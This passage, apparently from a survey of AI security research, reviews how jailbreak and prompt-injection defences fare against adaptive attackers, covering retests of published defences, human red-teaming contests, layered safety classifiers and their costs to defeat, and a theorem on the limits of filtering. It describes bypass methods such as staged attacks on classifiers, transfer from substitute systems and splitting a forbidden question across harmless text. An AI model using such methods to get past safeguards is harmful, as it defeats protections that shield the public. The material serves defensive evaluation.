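The training clearly helped, but testers could still break the ranking despite the perfect score on fixed attacks. The 11.7% is the success rate for one tester working alone, and the researchers usually gave each task to 17 people. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some tasks are harder than others, but a public service has far more than 17 potential attackers.

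### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or an automatic attack not adapted to the defence.

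The defences belong to four families.

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are meant to stop prompt injections. RPO is meant to stop jailbreaks, and uses a program to search for a protective prompt that defeats a collection of known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers is the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues tested against fine-tuning, used here to stop jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models on examples of prompt injections so that they learn to ignore them.
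- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text. Model Armor is proprietary, but the other three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON infers that the instruction came from the untrusted text.

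The two secret checks, MELON and Data Sentinel, had the most specific threat models. MELON relied on the attacker not knowing the substitute request. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against some adaptive attacks and the 2023 suffix search, and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes an attack, scores the result, keeps what looks promising and tries again. The gradient attacker is the suffix search of 2023, which needs the model's weights. It is unreliable, and the researchers used it only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training that improves as it is rewarded for successful attacks. The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of them, sending up to 800 queries to the target. The human attackers came from an online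 contest the researchers held, which offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people.

At least one of these attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of ten of the twelve defences. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past Data Sentinel in every case and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search attacker.

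For the other seven defences, the researchers used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack with the search attacker on two models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed without an attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
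|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, but the search attacker succeeded in three cases out of four. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was already safe.

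Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting reduced the search attacker's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would have raised the lower figures, and they note that results vary considerably between runs. Still, on the evidence in the table, some defences made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack. PIGuard made both models harder to attack, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

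The 2025 retest did not include systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen cases.

### The human contest

Contestants wrote text for an agent to read and watched its reasoning and tool calls. The organisers did not tell them which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

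The researchers could compare human contestants with the search attacker in 29 cases. Together, the contestants succeeded in all 29, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% after 800 queries. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case and only one had to succeed, whereas the search attacker ran only once. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

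How well a defence performed in the contest also depends on whether success is measured per submission or by whether anyone eventually got through. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before acting, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. MELON looks strong by the first measure, but it failed by the second. Rates per submission are also hard to interpret because contestants differ so much in skill and persistence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), but this is not good evidence that the filter helped the attackers.

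### Why fixed tests misled the developers

A success rate averaged over a fixed list of attacks is misleading, just as an average hid the weakness of TAR, the defence against fine-tuning. An attacker needs only the best attack he can find within his budget, and a developer can block every attack on the list without making that best attack much harder to find.

That can happen without any dishonesty. Researchers compile attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers then train or tune their defences on similar examples, so the test confirms that the defence recognises attacks of that kind. The attacker has the advantage of acting after the developer has fixed the design. When the search attacker received a description of MELON, for example, it soon found a way to make the planted instruction depend on which task the agent was doing, so that the instruction took effect in the real run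 but not in the comparison run. A list of attacks written before MELON existed would have included that idea only by luck.

The same thing had happened with image classifiers, a precedent Zou and colleagues cited in 2023. Researchers regularly broke published defences, including some from leading conferences, with variants of simple, known attacks. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the developer searched for new attacks on the current model throughout training, instead of using a list prepared in advance. Even then, it protected only against the kind of attack the developer searched for.

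Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models present a harder version of this problem. Researchers working on images usually limited the attacker to tiny changes, such as at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and could measure success by counting wrong labels. Even that well-defined problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, and people disagree about which replies are harmful.

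Image researchers also had programs that needed little computing power and found strong attacks better than any person could, so they could test a new defence by running them. No program does this reliably for language models. A developer who runs the available programs and finds no attack therefore learns less than an image researcher would have.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that defending against jailbreaks could in principle be easier than defending an image classifier. A classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a jailbreak defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context. The retests so far provide little evidence that jailbreaks are the easier problem. Six months before Nasr and colleagues published their results, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks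 on LLM Agents* that they had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### Attackers who can hold a conversation

Many automated tests send a single message and score the reply, but chatbot users can keep talking. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat window (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people had 30 minutes each. The researchers compared the red-teamers' results with those of six automated single-message attacks, counting the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

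| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | People, over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| RR (the method behind Circuit Breakers) | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The fourth defence, Cygnet, was closed, so the researchers could not run the automated attacks themselves. Its developers had reported that no automated attack worked, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Cygnet did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people, so automated scores are not reliable even for ranking defences.

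Unlike the programs, the red-teamers were human and could use several turns. The study cannot show how much each difference mattered. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback, because its attackers are all language models. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker tries to make another model do something its task forbids, such as revealing a password or accepting a paper because of forged review scores. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees each reply, but the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

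Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude or GPT-5.4, and they succeeded against Gemini in 1.0% of its contests. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising when the contests stopped.

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Given 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that record succeeded in none. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A real attacker can remove the defender's memory by opening a new chat, unless the provider keeps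 track across sessions.

The overall rates hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up, an attacker got Claude to reveal a protected password in 38 of 60 contests but never got it to accept the forged review scores. Gemini accepted them in 47 of 60. The same Claude model had resisted every instruction planted in tool output in the test by McCauley and colleagues. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but Claude's perfect score on one set of conflicts did not carry over to another.

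Jain and colleagues also tested a rule in the prompt, a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Attacks based on forged review scores stopped working, while attacks aimed at getting the password succeeded as often as before. It seems such a rule can be worth adding, as long as the developer doesn't assume it covers other kinds of attack.

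### Whether such attackers are realistic

Nasr and colleagues may have given their attackers more time and access than a criminal would have. They deliberately assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Someone running a shop's chatbot may reasonably care more about the resources an attacker would need.

The attacks mostly required modest effort. When the search attacker succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark had 15 attempts, and the red-teamers in the 2024 study needed about a quarter of an hour.

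The objection is stronger on the question of access. The search attacker received the detectors' confidence scores, the reinforcement-learning attacker used the probabilities the model gave to particular replies, and the gradient attacker needed the weights. A member of the public attacking a commercial chatbot would normally have none of these. The contestants also lacked them, though they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which many products hide.

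Someone who attempts prompt injection by planting an instruction on a web page may never see how the victim's agent responds, and may get only one chance. But the attacker can often practise on their own account with the same product. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks against the same model, 67.2% of the trials succeeded again. Against the other two models, only 11.8% did. So an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses is at a disadvantage, and testing a model with a fixed list of attacks that worked on another will understate its weaknesses.

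The attacker's query budget matters more as models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models in November 2026. The most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a test that stopped after 200 rounds would have missed the failure. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, though keeping protected text from leaking is a narrower task than recognising every harmful reply.

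Some developers now state the limits of the attacker they assume. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection on an adaptive attacker that knows how the defence works and is allowed 200 evaluations per case. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another such defence, claims robustness only against attacks written in advance. It also reports an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacking program never received a useful signal and so could not improve. The paper does not count that attack's failure as evidence that the defence would withstand adaptive attackers.

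## Classifiers beside the model, and what it costs to beat them

The small filters in the 2025 retest, such as PromptGuard and Protect AI Detector, did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. Earlier that year, Anthropic had published a more ambitious version of the idea that used language models as the classifiers, and had offered outsiders money to beat them. Those tests, and later ones by other groups, measured how many hours or dollars an attacker needs as well as whether an attack ever works.

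### Written rules and two checks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, reusable techniques that get detailed answers to most harmful requests in a field. They argue that a person without scientific training who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row and can't tell when one is wrong, so an occasional answer that gets past the safeguards is of little use. A technique that works nearly every time would in effect give that person a model with no safeguards.

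The system starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes both forbidden and permitted requests and answers. Programs translate these, reword them and put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

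Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token *t* it estimates

*s*ₜ = P(the complete reply will be harmful | tokens up to *t*)

The system cuts the reply off as soon as any estimate passes a threshold. It cannot undo a cut, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ). The researchers gradually shifted training towards this running maximum, which penalises even one false alarm in a harmless answer.

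### Thousands of hours against a prototype

The first version to face human attackers was a prototype that put strictness ahead of everything else. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would have refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, too many for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer all ten. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

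An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. In many of the best results, participants exploited the grading by rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or by drawing out very long replies that happened to cover many items on the grader's list.

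One report at first seemed to answer everything, but only because a fault in the installation let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The flag was correct, so a better classifier would not have helped.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. A simple model in the paper partly addresses this objection. If a weapon takes *N* steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer to each with probability 0.6, which is about how well the best participant did, the chance of getting all the answers is 0.6ᴺ, or 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can fill gaps from a textbook or another company's model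 needs fewer answers, so Willison's objection has most force when the attacker already knows some of the science.

### A cheaper version and a public challenge

To make the method practical, Anthropic built the classifiers from a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted content and narrowed the rules to chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The tests used 10,000 generated prompts, according to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. They also raised the computing cost by 23.7%. The narrow rules probably explain part of the low refusal rate. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary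 traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions, and 339 people got past at least the first. Those 339 sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's technique universal and another's borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

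Anthropic had warned in advance that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. Still, anyone who relied on the prototype's clean record would have expected too much of the practical version, because the prototype refused nearly half of its users' messages.

Anthropic points out that the challenge helped the attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test the recipe. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

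### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing at Anthropic revealed two weaknesses in the design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them, so the input classifier flagged nothing. An attacker could also get the model to reply in substitute words whose meaning was clear only from the question, which the output classifier was not given.

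To close both gaps, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, they first put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. The smaller classifier only flags exchanges for a closer check, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

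They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers from inside the main model:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the model's internal state at the current token, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed *a* to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Combining them works well because the two scores agree less closely on jailbreak attempts than scores from two separate classifiers do.

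Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. An attack that did so for all eight counted as universal.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
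|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus second classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well established, but the evidence for greater security is thinner. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The result in the last row is therefore consistent with a real improvement but does not prove one, even though red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system in that row.

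The zero for the two-stage system covers only one group of paid attackers, those in the reward programme. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attacking the layers one at a time

Defence in depth means placing several imperfect safeguards in a row. An attack has to get past every layer, so if one misses it, another can still stop it. The added security depends on whether the attacker can work on the layers separately.

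Suppose a system has three layers, each of which independently lets through one attempt in ten. An attacker who tries complete attacks at random, and learns only whether the whole thing worked, needs on average

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 attempts

If the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, a much shorter search is possible. The attacker finds something that passes the first layer, keeps it, looks for an addition that passes the second, and then does the same for the third. That takes

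10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts

A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the first figure to 10,000 but the second only to 40.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested whether such a staged attack works. Anthropic's system is private, so they built their own from open-weight models, with one classifier checking the input to Qwen3-14B and another checking its output. They made it strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. An attack that rewords requests persuasively never succeeded against this system on ClearHarm, a set of severely harmful requests. The staged attack, which added text to deceive each classifier in turn, succeeded on 71% of them when it could try 40 rewordings of each request. Finding the added text took 507 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

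Real layers are not as independent as the arithmetic assumes. The text that fooled the classifiers also distracted the main model, so with the classifiers switched off, the staged attack did worse than the rewording attack alone. Layers may also miss the same attacks, in which case even a blind search takes fewer than 1,000 attempts. A second classifier that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little protection, which is one reason to pair a classifier with a probe.

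The 71% result depended on knowing which component had blocked each attempt. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this at the time. They recommend that developers make refusals look the same whichever layer produced them. They also recommend running each request through all the layers, even after one has rejected it, because a quick refusal would otherwise reveal that an early layer had blocked the request.

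An attacker can get around these measures by practising on a different system. McKenzie and colleagues developed a second attack on a substitute they fully controlled, then used it on the original target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. The attack took 15 hours of computing on the same kind of chip. To save time, they picked the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, so an attacker without that access might do worse. To make this kind of transfer harder, they advise developers not to release their classifiers or closely related models, and to train the classifiers on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

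The study does not show that Anthropic's classifiers would fail in the same way. The classifiers in *STACK* read only finished replies, while Anthropic's check each reply as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work against that kind of check. They also avoided classifiers that read the question and answer together, because text in the question that fools the input check might fool such a classifier too. Anthropic's exchange classifier does read both together, which carries that risk, but it still did better than separate checks in human testing.

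### Hours of expert work

Two systems may both have a universal jailbreak even though one took much longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for several leading companies, therefore records how long its own experts need to break each model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in that time between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies gave the times as about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. By then, his team at AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried.

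Davies calls time a pretty rough metric. It depends on the attackers' existing tools as well as on the safeguard. The team jailbroke the first model in ten minutes because they already knew a public attack that worked on it. The time also varies with the request. For one model, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak a narrow set of requests on biological misuse, but around ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours.

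He credits the gains mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. In a public contest that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A standard measure of capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness, according to a summary of Davies's talk.

The time needed to develop a jailbreak did not keep rising for every model and subject. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

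OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports similar results, according to the security company Penligent. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks automatically. A large search by the developer does not by itself show that an attack will take much time or money.

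### FAR.AI's prices

Expert hours are hard to compare between organisations because each uses its own experts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison in dollars, based on running the same attacks on models from four companies.

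In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack techniques, largely from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, add misleading context or follow up on the reply. They can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tried 1,500 of these, 1,000 drawn at random by a program and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

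They used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half stated a harmful purpose. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 more, and they ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's goals.

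The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's 500 attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained any for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 the month after a dispute over a reported jailbreak of it.

FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.5, though AISI had needed only six hours to find one. The results are compatible because OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, and FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, whereas AISI's experts could develop new ones.

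The headline price is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which comes to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for a single attacker who stops at the first success:

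cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it unless at least half succeed. The attacker tries each remaining candidate on another 95, for a total of 103, the smallest number that can reliably distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If one candidate in ten passes the first test, the attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate instead of 103. The table gives the resulting prices.

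| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

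The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the estimate for a single attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that worked in every domain. The technical report supports only a narrower claim, that $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

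The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimated minimum for the average cost of a random search, not the cost of a successful attack. It is based on the rule of three, which implies that after 1,000 random combinations without a success, a random search would probably need at least 333 candidates on average. FAR.AI converts a limit of this kind into dollars. The same $14,200 appears wherever FAR.AI found no successful attack, so it reflects the amount of testing and cannot show which of the two models is stronger. It also applies only to random searches of this collection of techniques, and a lucky or skilled attacker could pay less.

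### Why the result is a floor

FAR.AI presents its Minimal Standard as a test that every leading model should pass. FAR.AI asks developers to block known techniques, and combinations of them, using defences that other companies already run. These include filters on input and output, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal state. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors can stop, though other attacks may still work on a model that passes.

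The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which defeated most of the twelve defences in the 2025 retest. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them for every technique and goal would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. FAR.AI also tested only chat, not agents with tools.

The automatic grader probably missed some successes as well. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the same grader recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but they still make the empty biology column weaker evidence than it looks.

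The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, which could make the models look worse than they are. Cunningham and colleagues had found that jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to newer research, this loss disappears as models become more capable.

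The ranking covers models from mid-2026, and FAR.AI plans to update it with each major release. A separate index from the following month shows similar results for some of the same models. In F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, several Claude models scored above 97, while Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20, well below its predecessor's 70.28. Grok 4.5 was also the most capable model its developer had entered, which fits Davies's view that robustness comes from deliberate investment.

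Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences of this kind, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are some reason for more optimism, because a year or more of work on layered safeguards had protected both models from attacks that still worked on their competitors.

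### When one success can serve many attackers

Measuring the resources an attack needs is useful because somebody can usually get past a safeguard, but products differ in how much that takes. A testable claim also has to state the resources available to the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes a related measure, the total computing power an attack uses. Attack methods can differ in this by orders of magnitude, which a success rate for a fixed number of queries does not show.

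The main objection is that only the first attacker has to pay to find a jailbreak. If finding it costs $14,200 and 1,000 people then use it, the search has cost $14.20 per user. Most of the techniques in FAR.AI's own toolkit began as other people's discoveries, and anyone could have found some of the material by searching the web for about fifteen minutes. A safeguard that is expensive to defeat may therefore become cheap to defeat within a month, even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

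How much this matters depends on how long a shared jailbreak keeps working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. An attacker who publishes a technique therefore risks losing it, so one who plans serious harm has a reason to keep it secret. But a fix may cover only the published wording. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas.

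A shared jailbreak may also fail on another model, or on the same model with different settings. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal* describes a jailbreak that worked on 99.4% of 179 harmful requests to Kimi K2.5, but on only 23.5% when the model used a high level of reasoning. On the newer Kimi K3, the rates were 20% and zero. Copying a jailbreak therefore takes almost no effort when the target is the same, but an attacker who switches targets may have to repeat part of the search.

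Dollar prices also leave out the risk of getting caught. Trying 333 candidates on eight requests each means sending nearly 2,700 harmful requests to the company that runs the model, before any full test. A provider watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers could close them well before the search succeeds. The transferred attack in *STACK* is more worrying in this respect, because the attacker does most of the work elsewhere and sends the target only about 40 queries per harmful request.

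A state or a well-funded criminal group can easily afford $14,200, so the number of suspicious requests may limit the attacker more than the money does. A company that reports how much it costs to break its safeguards should therefore also report how many such requests the search for a jailbreak took, whether the company would have blocked the attacker before the search succeeded, and how quickly it can disable a jailbreak that other people have started to use.

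## A proof that some harmful prompts evade any cheaper filter

By mid-2026 the best classifiers took far more time and money to beat than earlier ones, but there may be a limit to how hard developers can make them to beat. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

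### The theorem and its resource gap

The filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its designer may query the model freely during training, but the filter cannot use the model's weights when it runs. A filter could stop every attack by rejecting every prompt, so the theorem concerns filters that accept most innocent prompts. A program *G* represents honest users by generating the kind of prompt they would type.

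Take any such *G* and any language model *M* that needs about *t* steps of computation per token. Ball and colleagues prove that there exist another model *M*′ and another prompt-writing program *G*′ with three properties:

1. For any prompt *m* in a given set of harmful prompts, *G*′ can write a disguised version that makes *M*′ answer almost exactly as *M* would answer *m*.
2. On innocent prompts from *G*, *M*′ almost always behaves like *M*.
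3. No filter that takes far fewer than *t*ᶜ steps can do much better than guessing at whether a prompt came from *G* or *G*′.

The exponent *c* lies between 0 and 1, and the theorem guarantees only that some such value works. Suppose the model takes a trillion steps. If *c* is 0.5, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps, which is a millionth of the model's work. If *c* is 0.9, the limit rises to about 63 billion steps, or 6%. A filter that does 1% as much work as the model is clearly outside the theorem in the first case but might be covered in the second. (The theorem describes what happens as *t* grows, so these figures only illustrate the scale.)

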